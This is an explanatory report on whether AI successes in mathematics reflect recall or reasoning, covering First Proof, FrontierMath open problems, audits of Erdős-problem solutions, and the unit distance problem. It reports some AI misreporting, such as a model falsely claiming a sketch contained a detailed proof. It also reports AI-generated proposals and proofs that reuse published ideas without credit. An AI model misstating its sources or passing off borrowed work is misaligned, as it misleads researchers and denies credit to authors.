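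Passing a variant test is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears, because a model that adds correctly in base 9 may well have recalled the method for carrying, even though it has not recalled the answer.

### Problems with unpublished solutions

A variant still resembles something in the training text. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, instead uses ordinary problems from mathematicians' own research that they have solved but not published, so there is no finished solution to remember or look up. A model that depended on recall would fail these problems while solving published ones of similar difficulty.

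The project held three rounds in 2026, with ten problems in each.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who took part | Anyone | Four systems | Five systems |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal | Two or three referees per solution | About 30 expert referees |
| Solved by at least one system | Perhaps 8, some only partially | 7 | 10 |

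For the first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried roughly 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They dropped any question for which the models found an earlier answer that the mathematicians had missed. They then posted ten questions with encrypted answers and let people use any system, including ones that could search the internet.

Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that the best public models solved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own trials. Outside groups that built networks of public models solved only one more. The entries from OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeared to solve five and six problems, respectively. OpenAI's own count, in *First Proof submissions* (2026), was also five or more. Google's team said that nobody had intervened, but the organisers could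 not verify such claims.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) says that the solutions to First Proof's problems "have never been posted anywhere online". This was nearly true of the first round. A very short sketch of the answer to Question 1 had been on its author's homepage, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted the sketch and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof. More often, the overlap was with related work. Abouzaid and colleagues report that public models got two questions right, Questions 9 and 10, and closely related work was already in print for both. Question 9 extended a theorem that its author had published in 2024, although the model's proof differed from his. On Question 10, the model's method was faster than the author's, but she later traced its main idea to an earlier paper.

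In some of the wrong answers, as with the altered riddles, an expert can see that the model solved a familiar problem instead of the one it was given. Question 3 called for a random process with a certain long-run behaviour, and models often answered a similar question that somebody had already solved. On Question 2, some attempts dropped a condition and so proved an easier, well-known result.

In the stricter second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, with no human help after the start. They first tested candidate problems on public models under an agreement that the companies would not retain the text. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. None of these public models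 solved any of the ten remaining problems. The ten were therefore harder for AI than an ordinary sample of research lemmas, so the results probably understate what the systems could do with such a sample.

Referees saw the solutions under animal names, so they did not know which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Nature called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls models many times and checks their work), answered nine and passed on six.

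Results on individual problems are better evidence about recall than the totals. Problem 7 defined a new kind of geometric object, built from ways of joining letters with arcs. Its author believed the definition was completely new. The question was whether such an object can always be shrunk to a point. All four systems found that the answer was no, including the weakest, which passed no other problem. They can't have remembered a fact about an object that nobody outside the project had described. The problem was not especially deep, though, since the mathematicians who posed it had needed only a few hours to solve it.

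The results on Problem 2 were very different. Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. He set a version in which triangles could stretch and shrink, so his theorem no longer applied directly. Three systems solved it by translating his proof, two of them without citing his paper. They even labelled the lines with the same letters he had used. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do this fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. In the terms of the tiling example, most of this was adaptation, though ProofCouncil's construction for the second half surprised the referees. The systems could fetch papers from the internet, so they may have found his proof by searching.

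Abouzaid and colleagues observe that systems tended to do best when a problem was structurally similar to published results. Two of their cases complicate this. The human solution to Problem 10 adapted a published argument about groups to another kind of algebra, but no system did this well enough to pass. Only ProofCouncil solved Problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed heat equation. It used a published lemma differently from the human authors and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. The referees called the proof novel. It clearly recombined published work, and a search for the finished answer could not have produced it.

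On Problem 3, the people made a more distant connection than the AI systems did. The question was how often a weighted sum of random zeros and ones reaches its average. Its authors partly answered it by linking it to an old conjecture about how many subsets of a list of numbers sum to at least zero. None of the four systems noticed the link, although the conjecture was in print. ProofCouncil still passed with a different partial answer that the referees judged to contain new results.

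First Proof (2026) reported that by October ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven, with every problem solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees now scored attribution separately from correctness. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, so readers of the rest have to find out for themselves which steps came from somebody else.

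Success on these problems is strong evidence that a model didn't recall complete solutions. The model may still have drawn on a closely related published proof, as Problem 2 shows, or on an earlier answer that neither the authors nor the screening models had found. First Proof also has no matching set of published problems, so it can't measure how much recall adds to a model's results elsewhere.

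Each set of problems also works only once. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that their system Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second round, one with a partial result. But their paper appeared four months after First Proof published the solutions, and AI models judged Ansatz's answers, whereas First Proof used expert referees. The result therefore can't be compared directly with the seven problems solved in June.

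### Problems with no known solution

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there is no known answer to recall. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* explains that mathematicians write a verifier for each problem, a computer program that checks proposed solutions. This limits the benchmark to problems whose solutions a program can check. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs per problem and may search the web, and a mathematician confirms any solution that the verifier accepts.

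GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the problems, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and tried several times to settle. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that it was then the only solved problem in the benchmark and belonged to the category "Moderately Interesting". Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had obtained the solution from the model. A reader called this "Clever Hans territory", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

 

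The objection is fair when applied to a single success, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later solved the problem at least some of the time in Epoch's own fixed set-up. The result is therefore unlikely to have depended on hints from two particular people.

Adamczewski and Bloom offer a cleaner success rate because they tested AI systems on a fixed list of problems. Companies tend to announce successes and not failures, so it is unclear how many problems a model attempted. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then open on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, favouring interesting and difficult ones. Five AI systems each had $300 per problem to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the others solved none.

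Solving an open problem is evidence that a model did more than recall an answer, but failing to solve one doesn't show that it can only recall, since the people who tried these problems failed too. Even after a success, someone has to check the literature, because a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution. Adamczewski and Bloom say that controlled testing fixes the other weaknesses of announced results but not this one. Once a solution is online, any later model that can search the web may simply find it.

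### Training only on old text

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more radical test. Developers would train a model only on text from before relativity and see whether it could find the theory. Only the cutoff date of the training text would change. If a model trained on modern text could derive relativity but an equally capable model trained on the older text could not get near it, recall would be the natural explanation for the first model's success.

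The cutoff date determines what the test measures. If the text stops just before Einstein's 1905 paper, it already includes Lorentz's formula, and the model has to reinterpret that formula as Einstein did. If the text stops in 1911, a date Hassabis has suggested, it includes special relativity, and the model has to find the general theory, which Einstein completed in 1915. Either way, the model would have to change a concept, which neither an altered riddle nor a typical First Proof problem requires.

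Researchers have begun to train models on historical text. Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues (2025) described Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. They wanted models that could represent a period without hindsight, and were not looking for new physics. Each model trained on about 80 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's recent model trained on roughly 400 times as many. If a model like Ranke-4B failed to find general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it was too weak to do physics at all. A fair test would need a control model trained on modern text, with the same number of parameters and tokens, to show whether a model of that size can follow the theory when its training text explains it.

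Gathering more old text increases the risk of leakage. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, or a library may have misdated a newer book. One footnote that mentions Einstein could give away the idea. Later stages of training can also leak information, because the practice questions come from people who know later physics or models trained on it. Researchers can look for leaks by asking a model about later events, but a model that can't answer questions about the First World War may still have been trained on a page about curved space.

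The questioner can also leak part of the answer. Asking what follows if every observer measures the same speed of light gives the model one of Einstein's two starting points for special relativity. A vaguer question avoids this, but then someone has to decide whether a vague reply counts as the theory.

A modest version of the test is already practical. RealMath, a benchmark that Abouzaid and colleagues describe, takes its questions from papers posted after the tested models' training data ends. This requires no specially trained model, and the tested models keep all their modern knowledge. However, the questions need short answers that a computer can grade, and they ask for ordinary new results rather than new theories.

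### When the tests disagree

The results so far seem to conflict. The riddle study suggests that models from early 2026 relied heavily on memory, while First Proof shows that systems from the same year could prove results nobody had published. One possible reason is that the riddle study allowed no extended reasoning, whereas First Proof ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Another is that riddles, unlike most new research problems, have famous answers that can mislead a model. The answers to First Proof's Question 3 suggest that a model may be able to reason and still rely on memory when a problem looks familiar.

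To find out, researchers could give one model, at one setting, both unpublished problems and well-known theorems with a condition changed so that they become false. If extended reasoning removed the errors on the changed theorems, the riddle result would mostly reflect hasty answers. If the errors remained while the model kept solving unpublished problems, recall would be making a system that can reason less reliable. If the model instead did well on the changed theorems but failed on the unpublished problems, it might be able to adapt a method but not find the right combination of methods, or the unpublished problems might simply have been too hard.

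If a model did well on both, recall of finished answers would be a poor explanation of its success, but recombination would still be a good one. Only the historical test could show more than that. If a model with no trace of relativity in its training text arrived at the theory, it would disprove the claim that models never go beyond the concepts they were trained on. A failure would show much less unless the model trained on old text was otherwise as capable as the physicists of 1905.

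## How often an AI solution was already in the literature

Establishing where a particular announced solution came from requires a literature audit, which is a search for earlier work that begins after a system has solved a problem. Controlled tests can't establish this.

### How an audit works

An auditor looking for an earlier solution first restates the result in terms that other fields or earlier generations might have used, because a keyword search finds only papers that contain those words. The auditor then searches databases, follows citations backwards and forwards from related papers, asks specialists, and posts the solution publicly so that others can object to it. If an earlier solution turns up, the auditor compares the two arguments, since the system may have reached the same result in a different way. The system's written reasoning may also show that it found the earlier solution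 by searching.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe an audit of this kind at Google DeepMind. They found the audit harder and slower than checking the proofs. They thought their system was the first to answer one question, but a 1981 paper had already answered it in a passing remark, and its authors seemed not to know that anyone had asked the question. In 1947, Marshall Hall published a counterexample to a conjecture that nobody posed until decades later.

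If an audit finds an earlier solution, the new one was not the first. If it finds nothing, an earlier solution may still exist. Suppose a share π of the problems that a system solves already have published solutions, and an audit finds such a solution with probability *d*. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability that an earlier solution exists anyway is

π(1 − *d*) / (1 − π*d*).

With π = 70% and *d* = 90%, this probability is 0.07/0.37, or about 19%. If the audit finds only half of the earlier solutions, it rises to about 54%. It falls to zero only if *d* is 100%, and nobody can search every language, thesis and half-forgotten remark. The probability also depends heavily on π. For a famous problem, where specialists would probably have heard of a solution, π might be 5%, and the same 90% audit would leave a probability of about 0.5%. A clean audit is therefore much better evidence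 of novelty for a problem that many people have worked on than for an obscure one.

### The Erdős problems

Erdős posed more than a thousand questions across his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom's website, launched in 2023, collects them and labels each one open or solved. According to an explanation that Feng and colleagues quote, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one, so a problem labeled open may already have been solved.

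In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found papers he didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), list the ten as problems with previously published solutions, so all ten were cases of retrieval. They also list ten more on which the model found partial progress in print. The finds were still useful, because mathematicians had, according to Sawhney and Sellke, wasted effort on Erdős problems that somebody had already solved.

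From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems still labelled open. Aletheia's own checker marked 212 of the answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians examined those.

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| First known solution | 2 |
| First known solution to one part of a problem | 2 |
| Correct solution, but auditors later found an earlier one | 4 |
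| Aletheia found a published solution | 5 |
| Correct answer to a misread or faulty statement | 50 |
| Wrong answer | 137 |
| Unclear | 12 |
| No answer that passed Aletheia's checker | 488 |

Only the 13 answers in the first four rows addressed the problem Erdős meant. The 50 correct answers to the wrong question arose mostly because Aletheia interpreted a definition differently from the website, or because the problem statement had lost a condition. In one case, the mistake was in Erdős's own wording.

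Nine of the 13 problems already had published solutions. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning on the four rediscoveries and saw no sign that it had taken its solutions directly from the published ones. They concede that it may have absorbed the solutions in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". These four could therefore fairly be labelled "rediscovery or recall", since we can't tell from the record which one happened.

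At one point in the audit, Feng and colleagues had counted nine new solutions. By February 2026 only four were left, because outside experts and then members of the public had pointed to earlier work. None was removed because of a mathematical error. Older counts still circulate, including the five new solutions and eight old ones reported in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models.

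One of the rediscoveries, Problem 397, shows how elementary these problems can be. Write C(2*n*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. Erdős's question was whether only finitely many products of such numbers equal a product of different ones. Here is one example:

C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49) = C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50).

The small factors multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the left and 20 × 70 = 1,400 on the right. The left is 3.96 times as large, and C(100, 50) is exactly 3.96 times C(98, 49), so the two sides balance. For any whole number *a* from 2 upwards, set *c* = 8*a*² + 8*a* + 1. Then

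C(2*a*, *a*) × C(4*a* + 4, 2*a* + 2) × C(2*c*, *c*) = C(2*a* + 2, *a* + 1) × C(4*a*, 2*a*) × C(2*c* + 2, *c* + 1),

and the example is the case *a* = 2. There are infinitely many such equations, so the answer to Erdős's question is no. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof system called Aristotle, later found the same one. Only after that did anyone notice that the problem was a variant of a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

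### Solutions close to earlier human work

The hobbyists who took up the list that winter ran into the same difficulty. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* follows two of them, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without a degree. GPT-5.2 made little headway when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present the problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had already identified the problem as solved in its run earlier that month. The same kind of system can thus produce a redundant proof or find the paper that shows it is redundant, depending on what people ask it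 to do.

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. This time, nobody could find an earlier solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor, and says known methods were enough to solve it.

That description fits most of the early successes. Feng and colleagues listed ten problems, including their own four, for which language models had produced novel full or partial solutions by early February. Barreto, who helped to obtain four of the others, stresses that those four solutions closely follow earlier human arguments. Three appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. The fourth resembles a rough argument that Wouter van Doorn, an amateur mathematician, had posted in the comments on Bloom's website, where a search of journals alone would have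 missed it. Aletheia's solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published theorems. Someone later found an earlier solution to a sixth problem, number 281, although the model's proof was different.

The best candidate for a result beyond the existing literature was Problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums must be irrational. Feng and colleagues knew of published work on closely related problems but none that settled this one, and they did not think any earlier human argument had directly inspired Aletheia's. Aletheia's argument still used classical ingredients. It discards the first terms of the sum and applies a known criterion to the rest. In terms of the tiling example, this is adaptation or recombination, and the four DeepMind results lie at different points on that range. Experts judged that none of the four was enough for a research paper by itself, and that some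 were at the level of a student exercise for someone who knew the literature.

The October announcement and the December sweep together cover 23 problems. The AI systems located a published solution to 15, rediscovered the solutions to four, and solved four for the first time, in whole or in part. So about five in six already had a published solution. That fraction is not a reliable guide to AI mathematics in general. Feng and colleagues say that human results very rarely turn out to be redundant in this way, and they suggest that it happened so often here because the solutions were too simple to attract attention. They find it plausible that people had worked out the remaining solutions years ago and not thought them worth publishing. The high fraction may therefore reflect which problems the models of 2025 could solve more than how they solved them.

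Later figures are harder to divide into categories. In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Bloom's site listed 483 solved problems when Feng and colleagues wrote, and 565 when Quanta Magazine published its article in August or later. The total grew by roughly a dozen per month, about twice the rate from January 2024 to August 2025. Both rates include new proofs as well as old ones found by hand or with AI.

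### A route that specialists had not tried

Price's best-known result is harder to explain by the problem's obscurity. Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, where no number divides another. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*. The problem asks whether this sum can exceed 1 by more than a negligible amount when all the numbers in the set are very large. Specialists had worked on the problem, and their best upper bound on the sum was higher than 1.

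Price would ask a chatbot for a solution, give the answer to a fresh copy to check, and repeat until the result looked sound. He says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such proofs himself, so he probably didn't supply the idea for this one. In May 2026, he and Barreto published a paper about it with Terence Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University and others. Lichtman had proved a related conjecture about primitive sets in 2022.

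A random walk shows how the paper's central tool, a "von Mangoldt chain", works. The walk starts at a number *n* and divides it by a randomly chosen prime power that divides *n*. Each power of a prime *p* has probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, the walk can divide by 2 or by 4, with probability log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 each, or by 3, with probability log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44. These probabilities add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. The walk moves to 6, 3 or 4, and continues in the same way until it reaches 1.

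Every number on the walk divides the ones before it. A walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set, because if it visited two, one would divide the other. If the walk starts at a very large number chosen suitably at random, the probability that it visits a given large number *a* is close to 1/(*a* log *a*). The sum of these probabilities over the whole set is the probability that the walk visits some member, so it can't be more than 1, which is essentially the bound Erdős wanted.

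The weights log *p* come from the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists have used to study primes since the nineteenth century. The fact that they add up to log *n* is in every textbook on the subject. But people working on primitive sets had taken a different approach, and nobody had tried this formula on the problem. The solution is therefore a clear case of recombination. The audit is also more convincing than for Problem 397, because the people who found the method unfamiliar included a leading specialist on the question. The same applies, on a larger scale, to the counterexample OpenAI announced on 20 May to the planar unit distance problem, a far more famous Erdős problem.

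### Two cases from Google

Outside pure mathematics, it is often harder to tell whether two results are the same. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose and rank scientific hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question that his team had already answered in unpublished work. The team studied short pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside protein shells. A shell needs a tail to attach to a bacterium and inject the DNA, and it takes the tail from a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Tails usually fit only certain bacteria, so the question was how the same pieces of DNA had reached very different species. The team had found that the shells take tails from different bacteriophages, whose tails fit different bacteria. After two days, the co-scientist ranked this explanation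 first.

The system had access to the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails to spread. The researchers then believed that a shell could take a tail only from a phage in the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails outside the cell, and so from other phages. Penadés said that everything the system needed was already in print, in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. News reports had at first presented the result as a machine solving in two days what had taken people years.

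Because the result was unpublished, the system could not simply have recalled the answer, but most of the hypothesis was in the 2023 paper. The system only had to drop a restriction that the researchers had wrongly assumed. It may have reasoned that the restriction was unnecessary or never considered it, and the correct guess doesn't show which. As with Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, only the laboratory work showed that the guess was correct.

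In the second case, the result was new, although prior work at first seemed to undermine it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite computer programs and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49.

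Readers soon pointed to older methods that were at least as good. Shmuel Winograd had reached 48 in 1968, and Abraham Waksman had reached 46 in 1970. Winograd's method depends on the identity

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂.

The left side has two multiplications and the right side has three, but *x*₁*x*₂ involves only a row of the first matrix and *y*₁*y*₂ only a column of the second, so one can compute each once and reuse it. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices this way takes two new multiplications for each of the 16 entries, plus eight reusable products for the rows and eight for the columns, which makes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48.

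However, the identity holds only if *x*₂*y*₂ equals *y*₂*x*₂, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices. Programmers multiply large matrices by dividing them into blocks and treating each block, itself a matrix, as an entry. Winograd's and Waksman's methods then fail, so they solved an easier problem than Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's, which still work. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds of AlphaEvolve's method take about 255 million multiplications, and Strassen's takes about 282 million. An auditor who compared only the numbers of multiplications in the four methods would have wrongly called AlphaEvolve's result old.

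### Research proposals that reword published papers

Research proposals are easier to produce than proofs, because nobody has to show that the proposals are correct. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language technology to look for borrowed ideas in 50 documents written by AI systems. Of these, 36 were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using an earlier study's published code. The other 14 were examples that the creators of two such systems had chosen to make public.

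In the earlier study, experts had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to assume that each document was plagiarised and to try to find the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. For every 4 or 5, the researchers asked the source papers' authors to confirm the score.

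| Score | Documents | Confirmed by the source's authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 (18%) | 7 (14%) |
| 4 | 9 (18%) | 5 (10%) |
| 3 | 16 (32%) | |
| 2 | 14 (28%) | |
| 1 | 2 (4%) | |

The confirmed cases in the top two rows make up 24% of the documents. Including the cases where nobody could reach the authors raises this to 36%. Five of the 14 showcased examples were confirmed cases. One of them proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was the "weighted adjacency matrix" from a 2023 paper under a new name. The other parts of the method also matched.

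Software was poor at finding the sources. The researchers had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. When a model was given a disguised proposal alongside its source, it recognised the match about 89% of the time. When the models first had to find the source through an academic search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 proposals they were given. Most of the difficulty in such an audit therefore lies in finding the right paper to compare.

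The 24% figure could be too low or too high. The experts had limited time and may have missed sources, but the instruction to presume plagiarism may also have led them to overstate similarities, and in four cases the source's authors lowered a score by two points or more. A more serious problem is that the experts did not examine human proposals in the same way, so we don't know how many of those would have scored 4 or 5. The system also retrieved related papers before writing, so the borrowed methods may have come from that search and not from the model's weights. The study is strong evidence that readers' impressions of novelty are unreliable, but weaker evidence that AI systems borrow more than people do, and the models it tested date from 2024.

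### Missing credit and missing originality

How well a solution cites its sources doesn't determine whether it is new. When GPT-5 pointed to ten published solutions, it fully credited the sources but added nothing new. A solution that omits an important source can still prove something that nobody had proved. Complaints about credit are useful evidence of where a solution came from, because the person complaining usually knows the earlier work in detail and can identify the step it supplied, but they don't show that the rest of the solution was old.

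One of the ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026, from a model called Astra, improved the best known limit on how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 dimensions or more. Howlett reports that the proof depends on an argument presented as original, but that Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, and a collaborator had published the argument in 2016. Miller called this "research misconduct". If he is right about the source, the decisive argument was not new and the paper should have cited the 2016 work, but the improved limit was new either way.

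Another of the ten problems concerned groups, which are systems of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long asked whether every group is "sofic", meaning roughly that finite systems can imitate it as closely as one likes. OpenAI's paper gave an example of a group that is not sofic. Its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology had co-written. Thom still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. The press release had said that there had been no progress on the main result of any of the ten problems for at least a decade, which Thom's papers contradict. OpenAI later changed the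 wording.

In a third case, the researcher whose earlier work the AI built on had no complaint. Henry Yuen had studied games in which two players who can't communicate answer a referee's questions using quantum entanglement. If they play many copies of the game at once, their chance of winning them all should shrink quickly. In 2016 Yuen proved that it shrinks at a polynomial rate, and he left open whether it shrinks exponentially. With a polynomial rate of 1/√*n*, for example, the chance for 100 copies is 10%, but with an exponential rate of 0.9ⁿ it is less than 0.003%. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says he is pleased that the AI proof starts where his paper stopped. He adds that it gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that specialists in other areas of analysis probably know "in some collective fashion", which is a description of recombination. Yuen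 had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem a month earlier without much progress.

Each of the three solutions used published ideas to reach a result that was not in print, which supports the assembly claim and counts against simple recall. The missing citations are a separate issue. When a human author omits a paper they obviously followed, readers may reasonably suspect concealment. That suspicion fits a model less well, since its weights keep no record of its sources, but the people who publish its proof are still responsible for looking for them.

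Audits can't cover unpublished work. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a more capable internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that OpenAI had not yet released the proof. Smithsonian Magazine notes that two people were also working on the problem when OpenAI set its agents to it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the announcement raised questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for discoveries they haven't yet announced. An outside auditor can't check whether unpublished ideas reached a model through such use, though the company's own records might show whether they did.

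A committee of physicists audited the most ambitious of these proofs before releasing the material. OpenAI had submitted a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use for the force inside atomic nuclei, exists as a consistent mathematical object. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that the earlier work on which the construction rests was "not properly credited".

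The second finding is more informative than an ordinary complaint about a missing reference, because it comes from people who had checked the proof and concerns the foundation of the whole construction. In their statement, they don't identify the earlier work or say how far it had got. Nobody had completed the proof before, so OpenAI's model did more than recall it, but the statement alone isn't enough to tell whether the remaining step was small or large.

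## A worked case: the planar unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He returned to the question for decades and eventually offered $500 for an answer. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 such pairs. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*, since most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

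Mathematicians compare arrangements by writing the number of pairs as a power of *n*. Erdős found an arrangement with an exponent of at least 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a fixed positive number. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* increases, because log log *n* grows without limit, though very slowly. He conjectured that the largest possible exponent also approaches 1. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the exponent can't exceed 4/3, so a million points have at most roughly 100 million pairs, ignoring a constant factor. Nobody had substantially improved either bound when OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unnamed internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some arrangements, with *n* as large as one likes, the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

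### Erdős's grid

On a grid of whole-number points, a step of *a* across and *b* up has squared length *a*² + *b*². Eight steps have squared length 5, because 5 = 1² + 2² and we can swap the two numbers or change their signs. For 65, which is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², there are 16 steps. For 1105, which is a sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24²), there are 32 steps.

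Shrinking the whole grid by a factor of √1105, or about 33.2, gives those 32 steps a length of exactly 1. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, every point except those near the edge then has 32 neighbours at distance 1. That makes about 15.3 million pairs, compared with 2 million at unit spacing.

These numbers work because 5 × 13 × 17 = 1105, and each of the three primes is one more than a multiple of 4. Such primes factorise further in the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. For instance, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a step of squared length 65, such as (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Each further prime doubles the number of steps, so *t* primes give 4 × 2ᵗ steps, where the 4 comes from quarter turns.

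But each doubling requires a larger increase in the grid's size than the last. The next suitable primes are 29, 37 and 41, and each lengthens the steps, so the grid needs more points to hold them. For *t* primes, log *n* must be at least about *t* log *t*. That limits *t* to roughly log *n* / log log *n*, which is why Erdős's exponent falls as *n* grows.

### Replacing the grid

The new proof gets its doublings by keeping a fixed set of primes and enlarging the number system in which they factorise, instead of using ever larger primes. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* sets out the construction using number fields, which are systems made by adding solutions of polynomial equations, such as *i* or √2, to the fractions. A field's degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, so the field of numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are fractions, has degree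 2.

In the Gaussian integers, 17 = (4 + *i*)(4 − *i*), which gives one two-way choice. If √2 is also available, then 17 = (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2), and each of these factors splits again using *i*, so the same prime gives two choices, or four combinations. More generally, if a prime splits as far as possible in a suitable field L of degree *f*, then adjoining *i* to L gives *f* choices and 2ᶠ combinations from that one prime.

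In most of these larger fields, some numbers factorise into primes in more than one way. To restore unique factorisation, mathematicians factorise "ideals", which behave like numbers but don't always correspond to one. They sort ideals into classes, and dividing an ideal by another from the same class gives an actual number. If there are 1,024 combinations and ten classes, some class contains at least 103 of the combinations, and the proof uses the combinations in that class. It then divides each resulting number by its mirror image (the same number with −*i* for *i*), which gives a quotient of length exactly 1. With Gaussian integers, for example, (2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*)/5.

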